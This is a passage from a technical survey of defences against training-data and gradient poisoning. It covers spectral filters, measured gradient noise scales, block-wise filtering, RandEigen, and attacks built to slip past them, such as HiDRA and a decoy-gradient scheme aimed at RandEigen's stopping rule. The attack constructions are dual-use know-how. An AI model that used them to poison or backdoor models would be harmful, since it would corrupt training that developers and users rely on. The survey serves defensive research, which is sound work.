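*Sever* raises this weakness. It notes that a few large singular values alongside many small ones are common in practice, and Diakonikolas and colleagues would like a version of the filter that takes advantage of this. In this pattern, a few directions are noisy and many are quiet, so the effective rank is low. That reduces the data the defender needs, but it gives the attacker more quiet directions to exploit.

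The obvious remedy is to rescale each direction by its own clean variance before filtering. This is called covariance-aware mean estimation. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives the number of samples required as about d in principle, and about εd² for earlier computationally efficient methods. With a billion parameters and 1% poison, that is a billion samples in principle and ten million billion for those methods. Even with unlimited computing power, the defender would need about a billion gradients at a single parameter setting. Using effective rank in place of d doesn't help, because every direction has variance 1 after rescaling, so the effective rank equals d.

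A defender could instead exempt the few noisiest directions and apply a lower threshold to the rest. But they would need clean data to identify those directions, because an attacker can use poison to make a direction noisy so that the defender exempts it.

### When the bias outweighs the true gradient

Whether a shift of 0.28√λ₁ matters depends on the length of the true gradient, g. Let e be the error the attacker causes, so that training follows g + e. If e is shorter than g, the update still has a component along g, and a small enough step lowers the true loss. If the attacker can make e as long as g, they can set e = −g and cancel the update. If they can make e longer than g, they can raise the loss.

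The guarantee is therefore useful only if C√(ελ₁) is smaller than the length of g, where C is the constant in the bound. With a threshold of 9, C is about 3.

The gradient noise scale, N, turns this into a condition on quantities that researchers can measure. It is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average. It is also the batch size at which sampling noise in the batch average is as large as the gradient itself. Since the total variance equals both rλ₁ and N times the squared length of g, λ₁ must be N/r times that squared length. Substituting this into the condition gives

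ε < r / (C²N)

With C = 3 and an effective rank of 50, a noise scale of 1,000 allows up to 0.56% poison. A noise scale of 100,000 allows up to 0.0056%, or about one example in 18,000. The next section covers values measured in real networks.

The guarantee weakens when the noise scale N is large and most of the clean variance lies in a few directions. A large N is not a problem if the effective rank r is also large. In linear regression with d independent standard normal inputs and noiseless labels, for example, N is d + 1 and r is (d + 1)/2. The ratio r/N is one half for a model of any size, and the filter tolerates up to 5.6% poison.

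The guarantee also weakens as training proceeds. If the labels in the regression example are noisy, the variance of the gradients stays above some minimum while their average shrinks towards zero. N then grows without limit, and the guarantee eventually fails for any fixed share of poison.

Work on malicious machines has long used a similar requirement. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes a test in which the standard deviation of the submitted gradients must be smaller than the length of the true gradient times a constant that depends on the aggregator. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for a guarantee. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes that passing the test therefore requires the variance to converge to zero if the average gradient does.

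*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) checked the requirement by measuring the ratio of variance to gradient length over the first 100 steps of training. It compared the ratio at several batch sizes with the limits for two robust aggregators. These limits tighten as the number of malicious machines grows, and an adversary can break the guarantee wherever the ratio exceeds them. The tests count the variance over all parameters, but a spectral filter's condition counts only the variance in the noisiest direction, which makes the filter's condition milder by a factor of r.

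The usefulness condition holds early in training, when the true gradient is long and the attacker can only slow progress. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent with a bias of at most ζ reduces the gradient to a length of order ζ, and that further steps bring no improvement. Under the filter, ζ is C√(ελ₁). Once the true gradient is shorter than that, the theorem no longer guarantees that an attacker can't stall or steer training.

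Averaging the gradients in groups before filtering doesn't help. Averaging b examples divides the variance by b, but a group with a single poisoned example counts as poisoned, so the contaminated share rises by a factor of about b and the product ελ₁ stays about the same. Larger batches help in Data and Diggavi's setting only because the share of malicious machines stays the same however many examples each honest machine averages.

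### What no method can do

No method that knows only a bound on the variance can guarantee an error smaller than order √(ελ₁), as the earlier example of 0s and planted 10s showed.

Several results extend the same limit to training. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that any method ignoring who sent each gradient must have an error in the squared gradient of order ε times the variance. A filter that treats all training examples alike is such a method. Their own lower bounds match their upper bounds, but the proof of the lower bounds assumes the worst aggregator of a given quality, so a particular spectral filter might do better. Gaucher and colleagues quote a theorem that covers every distributed algorithm. With 1% malicious machines and B = 0, there are problems in which the final gradient is at least 5% of G, the spread among honest machines. With B² = 50, this lower bound rises to 7%.

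El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, that large models trained on user data cannot be both highly accurate and secure. In their proof, N users each send one vector, and f of the users are malicious. N − f of the vectors are at −Δ along some line, and the other f are at +Δ. The f vectors at +Δ could be the malicious ones, or they could come from genuine users while f of the vectors at −Δ are malicious. The mean of the genuine vectors differs by 2fΔ/(N − f) between these two cases. The defender sees the same vectors in both, so it has to give the same answer and must be wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

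They then argue that Δ should grow with √d. With one malicious user in a thousand and a trillion parameters, no filter can guarantee a squared error below a million, which means an error of 1,000 in units where each parameter varies by about 1.

This is consistent with the bound that does not depend on d. In the second case, one honest user in a thousand sends a vector exactly opposite to everyone else's and as long as possible. The clean variance in that direction is then about four billion and √(ελ₁) is roughly 2,000, so the error is within the spectral bound too. The proof shows that λ₁ can grow with the size of the model if honest users disagree in blocs.

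Real data probably contains milder versions of such blocs. If a thousandth of a training set is in a rare language, its gradients may share a direction that the rest of the data lacks, and a defender who looks only at gradients cannot tell that group from a planted one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that honest majorities can learn safely when every user has plenty of data from the same distribution, but this relies on each user averaging away their own noise, which a single training example cannot do.

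Robust rules can hurt training even without an attack. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits using 17 honest machines with very different data. The robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging, because honest machines with unusual data look like outliers.

### How much a worst-case limit predicts

Defenders of the theorem can fairly reply that it limits the harm from poisoning but doesn't predict how much will occur. If ε exceeds r/(C²N), the theorem doesn't guarantee progress, but training may still go well. To reach the limit, an attacker has to put every poisoned gradient at nearly the same point, just under the threshold, and aim them all against the true gradient step after step. *Sever* reports limited damage even from attacks tuned against it, though its tests used small convex models.

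The defender can also do better by assuming more about the attacker or the data. If the attacker can change labels but not inputs, Liu and colleagues reduce the error from order √ε to order ε. In a network with one output, each example's gradient is a vector that doesn't depend on the label, multiplied by a number that does. A false label can change the gradient's length or reverse it, but can't otherwise change its direction. Their method discards the examples for which that number is largest. An attacker who writes whole documents for a web-scraped training set can choose the inputs too.

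Momentum helps when training is spread across many machines. Each machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out its sampling noise. Ruan and colleagues prove that this noise then drops out of the final error, though the error from disagreement between the machines' datasets remains. In their tests with 4 malicious machines out of 17, momentum reduced the error under all three attacks but did not close the gap to training on honest machines alone. Momentum helps little when a defender filters single examples, because the spread then comes from differences between examples, not from noise in any one of them.

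The lighter tails described in the previous section give the most general improvement. If the clean gradients have bounded fourth moments, which limits how often very large values occur, the error falls from order √ε to order ε^(3/4). At 1% poison that is 0.03 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. Bounds on higher moments bring the error closer to order ε. In the usefulness condition, the tolerable share of poison becomes (r/(C²N))^(2/3). A defender who could tolerate 0.01% poison under the variance bound alone could now tolerate about 0.2%.

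To get the improved rate, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* requires nearly equal variance in every direction as well as light tails. For normal data with 1% poison, the lowest-variance direction must have at least roughly two-thirds of the variance of the highest, which rules out a network whose gradients vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) does not require equal variances, but the bound on the fourth moments must have an algebraic proof of a particular form. In either case, the defender has to know how the clean gradients of a real network are distributed.

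## How large the clean gradient spread is in real networks

Under the usefulness condition from the previous section, the spectral filter guarantees progress only while the share of poison ε stays below r/(C²N), where N and r are the gradient noise scale and effective rank of the clean gradients, and C is the constant in the filter's error bound. Researchers have measured N in hundreds of training runs. Their measurements of r are much weaker, and most use a slightly different definition from the one the filter needs.

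### Measuring the noise scale from two batch sizes

A trainer can measure N without computing per-example gradients. The average gradient of a batch of B examples has an expected squared length of |g|² + T/B, where g is the true gradient and T is the total variance. Measuring this at two batch sizes therefore gives both T and |g|², and N is T/|g|².

Suppose the average squared length of the gradient is 11 for batches of 1,000 examples and 2.25 for batches of 8,000. The difference of 8.75 equals T × (1/1,000 − 1/8,000), so T is 10,000. Subtracting T/1,000, or 10, from 11 gives |g|² = 1, so N = T/|g|² is 10,000.

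Training on several processors provides both figures without extra computation. Each processor computes the gradient of its own small batch, and the system averages these into the gradient of one large batch. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with large batches four or eight times the size of the small ones, and smoothed the results over many steps. Changing the ratio made little difference.

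McCandlish and colleagues wanted N as a guide to the most efficient batch size, a use that assumes the loss curves equally in every direction. Aach and colleagues found that N overestimates this size for image classifiers and underestimates it for generative models. These errors do not affect the filter's condition, which uses only the ratio of T to |g|².

### What 433 training runs found

The OpenGNS dataset covers three kinds of model. The 180 classifier runs trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. The 178 language model runs used FineWeb, a collection of web text, and 75 runs trained diffusion transformers, which generate images, on ImageNet photos.

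| Model | Parameters | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 11 to 179 million | Up to tens of thousands of images |
| Language models | 22 million to 1 billion | Up to about a million tokens |
| Diffusion models | 11 to 169 million | Hundreds of images |

N rises as the loss falls. At a given loss, N is roughly the same across model widths, at least under the scaling recipe that Aach and colleagues used, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rate to the width. Larger models still end up with a larger N because they reach lower losses. The defender's margin is therefore smallest late in training and in the models that reach the lowest loss.

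N also depends on how well the run is tuned. Raising the learning rate of one language model by factors of 8 and 16 changed N almost tenfold. Well-tuned runs gave similar values of N, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

The language-model figure needs converting from tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to sequences, because a filter would remove whole sequences of text. If every sequence has 1,000 tokens, a noise scale of a million tokens is a noise scale of 1,000 sequences. This conversion holds even though the tokens in a sequence are not independent, provided that both batches consist of whole sequences. However, a million is not the noise scale of individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to have related gradients, so a batch of unrelated tokens would be less noisy than a batch of the same size made of sequences.

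All the runs used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's usual gradient size. The dataset holds the gradients from before this rescaling, and Aach and colleagues did not save the optimiser's state. The usefulness condition describes plain gradient descent and is probably too lenient for AdamW, which makes a small bias in a parameter with tiny gradients much larger relative to the rest of the update.

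The largest model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, whereas leading models often have more than 100 billion parameters and train on trillions of tokens. Those models reach lower losses, so their N is presumably higher.

### How many directions carry the spread

Published figures for effective rank are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. Suppose one direction carries half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The filter's definition, total variance divided by λ₁, gives an effective rank of 2. The entropy-based definition common in machine learning gives 63, and counting the directions needed to reach 95% of the variance gives 901. The entropy figure is never below the filter's r, and the 95% count is never much below it, so both tend to overstate the spread relevant to the filter.

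Small samples have the opposite effect. With only 200 gradients, a true effective rank of 10,000 would measure below 200. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) used 200 examples per task to estimate the rank of per-example gradients in small transformers. To save computation, a related measure in the paper used only the first 50,000 parameters, which favours the embedding weights and early layers.

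The largest models with published figures have 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that 95% of the sampled gradient variance lies in about 96 directions for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen3-14B and 107 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. In all three models, the top 64 directions carried between 86% and 91% of the variance. The largest of these must carry at least 1/64 of their combined variance, so the filter's r could be at most about 74 in these samples. However, the paper used only 200 text samples per model and warns against reading the figures as the rank of the full population. Its gradients also appear to be those of the model's internal activations, not its parameters.

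*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) measured parameter gradients on 512 text sequences, one weight matrix at a time, and found that how concentrated they were depended on the matrix. It is hard to work out the effective rank r of the whole network's gradient from these separate measurements. Suppose 12 matrices each have an effective rank of 20 and the same total variance. The effective rank of the combined gradient is still 20 if their noisiest directions vary together, because the same examples have large gradients everywhere, but it is 240 if they vary independently.

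Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that gradient noise is largest roughly in the directions where the loss curves most. In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, about 20 directions dominated. Within a single fully connected layer, the noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

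This supports the earlier concern that attackers can exploit directions in which clean gradients vary little. A direction with a hundredth of the largest curvature would have a clean standard deviation between a hundredth and a tenth of that in the noisiest direction.

The effective rank r could also be much lower than 20. In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in their theory that noise follows curvature and that the variance of the j-th noisiest direction falls as j^−q, with q above 1. If real gradients followed this pattern from the first direction, r would be about 10.6 for q = 1.1, 2.6 for q = 1.5 and 1.6 for q = 2, however many parameters the network had. These figures would be higher if several of the top directions had roughly equal variance.

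Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, found that only two or three directions stood out in the parameter updates of transformers with 51 and 124 million parameters. Each update already averages many examples, so the low rank of the training path doesn't measure the spread between examples that a filter faces.

An r between 10 and 100 is a reasonable working range for these networks, but no one has measured r directly for a whole large model.

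### Heavy tails make the variance itself unreliable

A defender could tolerate much more poison if extreme clean gradients were rare, but measurements in language models mostly suggest that they are not. Researchers describe how common extreme values are with a tail index, which is 2 for normally distributed noise. Below 2, extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite, and estimates of it keep growing as more examples are added.

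In *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026), a 70-million-parameter language model had gradient noise consistent with an index of about 1.5 during pre-training. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports an index near 2 for the attention matrices of a 287-million-parameter model, but between 1.18 and 1.27 for one set of matrices in its feed-forward layers. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution in a small language model, at the start of training and 4,000 steps later.

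A low index would leave the filter without a stable λ₁ from which to set its threshold. At an index of 1.5, the measured variance grows with the cube root of the number of examples, so a thousand times more examples would make it ten times higher. At 1.2, it would be a hundred times higher. The error that no method can avoid also rises, from order √ε to order ε^(1/3) at an index of 1.5. At 1% poison, that is about 0.22 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants and the change in how the spread is measured.

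These estimates may exaggerate the problem, because pooling coordinates of very different sizes can make normal noise look heavy-tailed. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* pools many gradient coordinates into one estimate, which it presents as descriptive only. Even so, a defender cannot use this evidence to justify assuming the light tails that the better error rates require.

### What share of poison the guarantee tolerates

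The figures below are an original calculation from the usefulness condition, not a published result. They assume N = 10,000, a plausible value for an image classifier late in training, and use two values of r from the working range and two values of C². For small ε, C² is the filter's threshold (in multiples of the clean variance) minus 1. C² = 8 therefore matches the threshold of 9 in the previous section, and C² = 1 would need a threshold of 2.

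| Effective rank | Largest ε with C² = 1 | Largest ε with C² = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 100 | 1% (1 in 100) | 0.125% (1 in 800) |

Only the most favourable case reaches 1%, the bottom of the range that Lee and colleagues consider practical for an attacker. It combines the higher rank with a threshold so tight that the defender must know the clean variance to within a factor of two. A language model with N = 1,000 sequences could tolerate ten times as much in every case. A diffusion model with N = 500 could tolerate 20 times as much, or 2.5% when r = 100 and C² = 8.

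The defender also needs a batch of about r/ε examples, as the previous section explained. At the largest tolerable ε, that is C²N examples, whatever the rank. With C² = 8 and N = 10,000, the batch would need 80,000 images, more than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

The table may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out a simple check on gradient length. With an N of 10,000, a typical clean gradient is about 100 times as long as the average gradient, since most of its length is noise that cancels across examples. To reach the limit in the table with an r of 10 and C² = 8, the attacker must plant gradients about 8,000 times as long as the average gradient. These would be about 80 times as long as a typical clean gradient, so even a crude length check would remove them.

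If the check admits only gradients of typical length, the attacker needs 1% of the examples, all with gradients pointing directly against the average, to cancel the update. In general, the fraction needed is about 1/√N. The variance test doesn't catch this poison at the ranks considered here, because the poison adds variance of about λ₁/10 when r is 10 and about λ₁ when r is 100, both well under a threshold of 9.

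Liu and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind, in which removing the longest ε share of gradients leaves an error of order ε√d. Here d is the number of parameters, and √d represents the length of the longest clean gradient. The √d factor disappears if clean gradients have a fixed maximum length, but Liu and colleagues consider that assumption too strong, and the evidence on heavy tails supports them. If the defender has to keep clean gradients that are ten times longer than usual, the tolerable share of poison falls from 1% to 0.1%.

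### Why averaging in groups barely helps

Filtering the averages of groups of m examples leaves the error bound about the same, because the share of contaminated groups rises almost as fast as the variance falls. That share is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, slightly less than mε.

With 0.1% poison and groups of 100, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the share of contaminated groups rises to 9.5%. Their product falls by about 5%, so the error bound improves by about 2.4%. The contaminated share also exceeds the roughly 3% that *Sever*'s proof covers. With groups of 1,000, 63% of the groups would contain poison, and no filter can recover the clean average when most of its inputs are contaminated.

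Poison that just passes the test on single examples also just passes it on groups of m, so the attacker doesn't need to change it. Averaging dilutes a poisoned gradient by a factor of m but reduces the clean noise only by √m, so the poison lies √m times closer to the clean groups, measured in their standard deviations. The share of contaminated groups is also m times the share of poisoned examples, so the ratio of extra variance to clean variance stays the same.

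Longer text sequences behave like larger groups, because a sequence's gradient is an average over its tokens. If the trainer packs a 250-token poisoned document into a 1,000-token sequence with clean text, the whole sequence counts as contaminated. The share of poisoned sequences can then be four times the share of poisoned tokens.

### When the attacker can change only the labels

Another reply is that many attacks affect only a small part of the gradient, so a defender could filter only the last layer, which has far fewer parameters than the whole network. But the spectral bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so having fewer doesn't in itself improve it. Filtering only the last layer also leaves the other layers exposed, because an attacker who controls the inputs may find examples whose gradients are ordinary in the last layer but harmful elsewhere.

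The reply works better when the attacker can change only the labels. In that case, Liu and colleagues reach an error of order ε for a network with one output. With q outputs, the error is of order ε√q. A false label can change only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which form a vector of q numbers. Each example's gradient is this vector multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the label. The method discards the ε share of examples with the longest vectors.

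Discarding the examples with the longest vectors limits the effect of any poisoned examples that remain. No surviving vector can be longer than k, the length of the longest clean vector. If a longer one survived, it would be poisoned, and so would every discarded example, since their vectors would be longer still. That would be more poisoned examples than the attacker controls. If the matrices stretch any vector by at most a factor of A, the proof bounds the error by 4εAk.

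The √q comes from k, because a vector with q entries of a fixed size has a length proportional to √q. Under cross-entropy, the vector is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so its length never exceeds √2. This holds even for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one output for each, where √q is about 224.

The noise scale still limits the result. Every clean gradient is at most Ak long, so when N is 10,000, Ak must be at least 100 times the length of the average gradient. The bound therefore guarantees progress only when the poison fraction is below 0.25%, and the limit is lower if some clean gradients are much longer than the rest. The 0.25% limit is still 20 times what the variance bound allowed at r = 10 and C² = 8, and twice what it allowed at r = 100.

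In experiments, the method worked under far more corruption than the proof covers. When Liu and colleagues replaced 45% of CIFAR-10 labels with a specific wrong class, accuracy was 71% with the method and 48% with ordinary training. However, they changed the labels by fixed rules, not with an attacker choosing them to get past the filter.

The label-only result suits a company that collects its own images and pays outsiders to label them, but it doesn't apply to language models trained on web text. In that text, each token is the label for one position and part of the input for the next, so whoever writes the text controls both the inputs and the labels.

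## Whether the filter can be run as the theorem requires

The limits in the previous section assume that the defender can find the direction in which the gradients vary most. *Sever*'s tests did this with at most a few thousand dimensions. The textbook calculation is infeasible for a billion-parameter network.

Ordinary training adds up the examples' gradients as it goes and keeps only the sum, which takes 4 GB for a billion parameters at four bytes each. A filter has to compare the gradients of individual examples, and storing 1,000 of them takes 4 TB. The 80,000 examples that the guarantee needed in the previous section, with a noise scale of 10,000 and a threshold of 9, would take 320 TB. The covariance matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and takes 4 million TB.

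Time is as much of a problem. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena put the exact calculation at about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 dimensions. The time grows with the cube of the dimension, so the same core would need nearly five billion years for a billion dimensions.

### Finding the direction without storing the gradients

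A defender can avoid storing either the matrix or the gradients. The usual method, power iteration, starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of largest variance, gradually turning it toward that direction. In the earlier example of ten gradients, the variance was 0.6 horizontally and 9.6 vertically. Starting from (1, 1), one multiplication gives (0.6, 9.6), which is 16 times as tall as it is wide, and a second raises the ratio to 256.

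The multiplication doesn't require the matrix itself. For a current direction v, the defender can do the following.

1. Compute each example's projection, which is how far its gradient extends along v.
2. Subtract the average projection from each one.
3. Add up the gradients, each multiplied by its own result from step 2, and rescale the sum to length 1. This is the new v.

An example's projection is the rate at which its loss changes as the parameters move along v. Forward-mode differentiation computes that rate alongside the loss for every example in the batch, in one forward pass and without computing any gradients. The sum in step 3 is the gradient of a weighted loss, so an ordinary backward pass can compute it. One step of power iteration therefore takes about as much compute as two training passes over the batch, and needs memory for a few 4 GB vectors. The projections also give the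 scores used to decide which examples to remove.

The number of steps depends on how much one direction's variance exceeds the others'. By a bound from Lee and colleagues, a search that starts from a random mix of 1,000 gradients needs at most about 80 steps to get within 10% of the largest variance. The search is slow when many directions have almost the same variance, but then it matters little which one it finds. If the attacker's direction has nine times the variance of any other, its share of v grows ninefold relative to the others at each step, so a few steps are enough. The 10% error also has little effect, because a defender who raises the threshold by 10% to allow for it lets the attacker shift the mean only about 5% further.

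### The price in repeated passes

Suppose the defender uses ten steps of power iteration, or 20 training passes, to find one direction. Removing examples changes the direction of largest variance, so the search has to start again. The standard randomised filter can run for up to 2εn rounds, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 1% poison, that is up to 20 rounds, or 400 passes per model update. Even three rounds would make each update take about 60 times as much computation.

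*Sever* filters after training has settled, but this doesn't reduce the compute the search needs for a language model. Language models train on most of their text only once, so a single pass over the data takes about as much compute as the whole training run. Ten steps of power iteration take as much compute as 20 training runs, and *Sever* then refits the model after each round.

A defender can avoid most of this computation by searching for the direction on a random 1% of the data and then scoring every example with one forward-mode pass. Each round takes a little less compute than one training run, and the refit takes another run, so three rounds add about six runs. Refitting from the existing parameters could reduce that further. The sample has to contain roughly r/ε examples, where r is the effective rank, or sampling noise may hide the attacker's direction. With a sample, the theorem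 holds only up to the sampling error.

### Splitting the gradient into blocks

As a different shortcut, researchers in federated learning cut each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates, ran the filter separately on each block and joined the results. The covariance matrix of one block takes only 4 MB.

This weakens the guarantee, because the attacker can use the full allowance in every block at once. With 1% poison and a threshold of 9, the attacker can shift the mean of one block by 0.28 clean standard deviations. Equal shifts in c blocks combine into a total shift √c times as large, as the errors in separate coordinates did earlier. A model with a billion parameters has a million blocks, so the total shift is 280 clean standard deviations. Since c is proportional to the number of parameters d, the bias is of order √(εd), the same as for the trimmed mean.

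Larger blocks reduce the bias, but they slow training by more. When Lee and colleagues timed block-wise filtering, one training step took 35 seconds with blocks of 1,000 and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000. That fivefold increase in block size reduces the bias by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2.

The factor of √d assumes that clean gradients vary equally in every block. If they don't, and the defender sets a separate threshold for each block, the bound weakens by less. A block's largest variance can't exceed its total variance, and these totals add up to rλ₁ over the whole gradient. The combined bias is therefore at most of order √(εrλ₁), which is √r times the bound for the whole vector. At an effective rank of r = 100, splitting into blocks weakens the bound by at most a factor of ten, rather than 1,000.

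The tolerable share of poison falls by a factor of r, to 1/(C²N), so even a factor of ten matters. For the image classifier in the previous section, with N = 10,000 and C² = 8, the tolerable share is about one example in 80,000. The defender would also need to estimate the clean variance reliably in every block.

### HiDRA, an attack on block-wise filters

Choudhary and colleagues designed the HiDRA attack to exploit this weakness. It picks the direction opposite the average of the clean gradients, because shrinking the average update stops the model from learning. It then places all the poisoned vectors at one point in that direction, chosen to keep the variance just under the threshold, as in the earlier calculation. HiDRA does this separately in each block, so the filter removes none of the poisoned vectors.

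With 20% poison and a threshold of √20 times the clean variance, the planted vectors can sit about 4.5 clean standard deviations from the clean mean and shift the block's mean by about 0.9 standard deviations. The largest network tested had 1.7 million parameters, or 1,700 blocks, so the combined shift is about 37 standard deviations. Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias in the tenth round of training and found that it grew with √d almost exactly as predicted. Earlier attacks produced much smaller biases.

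The training experiments used small image classifiers and 100 simulated participants, 20 of them malicious. The HiDRA attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST (handwritten digits), by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Several models that would have exceeded 80% accuracy ended below 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting.

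When the malicious participants could not see everyone's gradients and estimated the clean average from their own data, accuracy still fell by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 26 on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 5% of participants was enough to severely degrade the Fashion-MNIST model, while accuracy on the other two datasets fell most sharply between 10% and 20%.

HiDRA is not stealthy, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. Its poisoned vectors are identical, so a defence that checks for identical vectors would find them. But it shows that the bound for block-wise filters is tight when every block has the same threshold, and that the bias the bound permits is enough to ruin a model.

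### Is the bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that no strong aggregator can easily avoid the computationally intensive step. They describe a set of vectors for which a good robust mean immediately gives the direction of largest variance.

1. Draw clean vectors from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Their typical length is √d.
2. Choose two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, and plant half the poison along each, also at distances of about √d, so that length doesn't give it away.
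3. Subtract the robust mean from the plain mean. The difference points roughly along b₁ + b₂, and the vectors that extend furthest along it are the planted ones.
4. Take two planted vectors that are perpendicular to each other. The difference between their directions is b₁ − b₂, which is the direction of largest variance.

Steps 3 and 4 take little time, so a fast robust aggregator would also give a fast way to find that direction for these inputs. Choudhary and colleagues know of no fast way to do this and conclude that the bottleneck is hard to avoid.

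The reduction links the two problems but doesn't show that either is slow to solve. The accompanying footnotes give approximate methods a running time of order n²d, up to logarithmic factors. For a batch of 1,000 gradients in a billion dimensions, that is roughly a trillion times faster than the exact method, which takes order d³.

A filter also needs less than the reduction requires. In this set, the variance is εd/2 along b₁ − b₂ and (1 − ε) times that along b₁ + b₂, so with 1% poison, power iteration would take hundreds of steps to tell the two directions apart. But the planted vectors extend far along both, so a filter that stopped at either direction, or at almost any mix of the two, would expose poison. Block-wise filtering is necessary only if the filter forms the d × d matrix, and power iteration never does.

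### RandEigen

Choudhary and colleagues suggested randomised defences. Kolluri and Saxena, two members of that group, then worked with Lee and colleagues on RandEigen, a randomised defence that compresses each gradient and filters the compressed versions.

1. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that turns its d entries into k, where k is 100 times the natural logarithm of d. For a billion parameters, k is about 2,100. A random projection of this kind approximately preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them.
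2. Find the direction of largest variance among the compressed gradients by power iteration.
3. Measure each compressed gradient's distance from the mean along that direction. Remove it with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
4. Repeat until the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds. Also stop after 2εn rounds, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain.
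5. Average the original, uncompressed versions of the gradients that survive.

The standard filter needs to know the clean variance, which a defender without clean data can't measure directly, and HiDRA targets the resulting threshold. RandEigen, whose stopping rule is meant to solve this problem, needs only the poison fraction ε.

Once the gradients are compressed, extra filtering rounds take almost no computation. The compressed versions of 1,000 gradients occupy about 8 MB, and later rounds don't have to return to the model. Most of the computation is in the compression. The random matrix for a billion parameters would occupy about 8 TB, so the defender has to regenerate its entries as needed. Applying it to 1,000 gradients takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10¹⁵ for 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Compression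 therefore adds about two-thirds to the arithmetic, far less than dozens of extra passes would. The trainer still has to produce each example's gradient separately, if only briefly, which loses some of the efficiency of processing examples together.

Lee and colleagues measured one aggregation step at 2.1 to 2.8 seconds for a small image network with 100 participants, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for block-wise filtering and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. They also report a roughly 20-fold speed-up on BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters. That comparison is doubtful, because their tables give block-wise filtering the same time, 37.68 seconds, for BERT and for an image network about 500 times smaller.

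Lee and colleagues then attacked both kinds of filter with HiDRA at 20% poison.

| Task | Plain averaging, no attack | Block-wise filtering under HiDRA | RandEigen under HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | 94.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Block-wise filtering did about as badly as no defence, which gave accuracies of 10.0%, 8.8% and 44.8%. RandEigen kept nearly all the accuracy, and without an attack it lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

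### What RandEigen's theorem promises

RandEigen's proven guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Lee and colleagues prove that, for poison fractions ε up to 1/12, the bias averaged over the filter's random choices is at most √20 × (2/ε + 2) clean standard deviations. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it gets worse as poison becomes rarer, whereas the bound for the standard variance test improves.

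| Poison | RandEigen's proved limit on the shift | Largest shift under a variance test with threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (1 in 12) | 116 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 903 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 8,953 | 0.09 |

All shifts are measured in clean standard deviations along the noisiest direction. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's bias at 1% poison is √(εd), which is less than 903 for any network with fewer than about 80 million parameters. All the image networks in these experiments are much smaller.

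The limit is also too large to satisfy the usefulness condition. With a poisoned fraction of 1/12, progress is guaranteed only if the average clean gradient is longer than 116 clean standard deviations. At a noise scale of 10,000 and an effective rank of 100, the average clean gradient is a tenth of one standard deviation long.

The 2/ε probably comes from a loose proof, which treats every vector within a distance of order 1/ε as harmless and then shows only that the final mean is within roughly that distance of the clean mean. RandEigen may do much better in practice, but its guarantee is too weak for a defender to use.

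The stopping rule has a more serious problem, which appears when the algorithm is worked through with an attacker in mind. An attacker might plant ten of 1,000 gradients, placing eight together, a million standard deviations of the clean gradients from the mean in one direction. The other two are decoys, placed about two million out on opposite sides of the mean, along a perpendicular line. The attacker adjusts the decoys' distance so that the variance along their line equals the variance that will remain in the direction of the eight once the decoys are gone.

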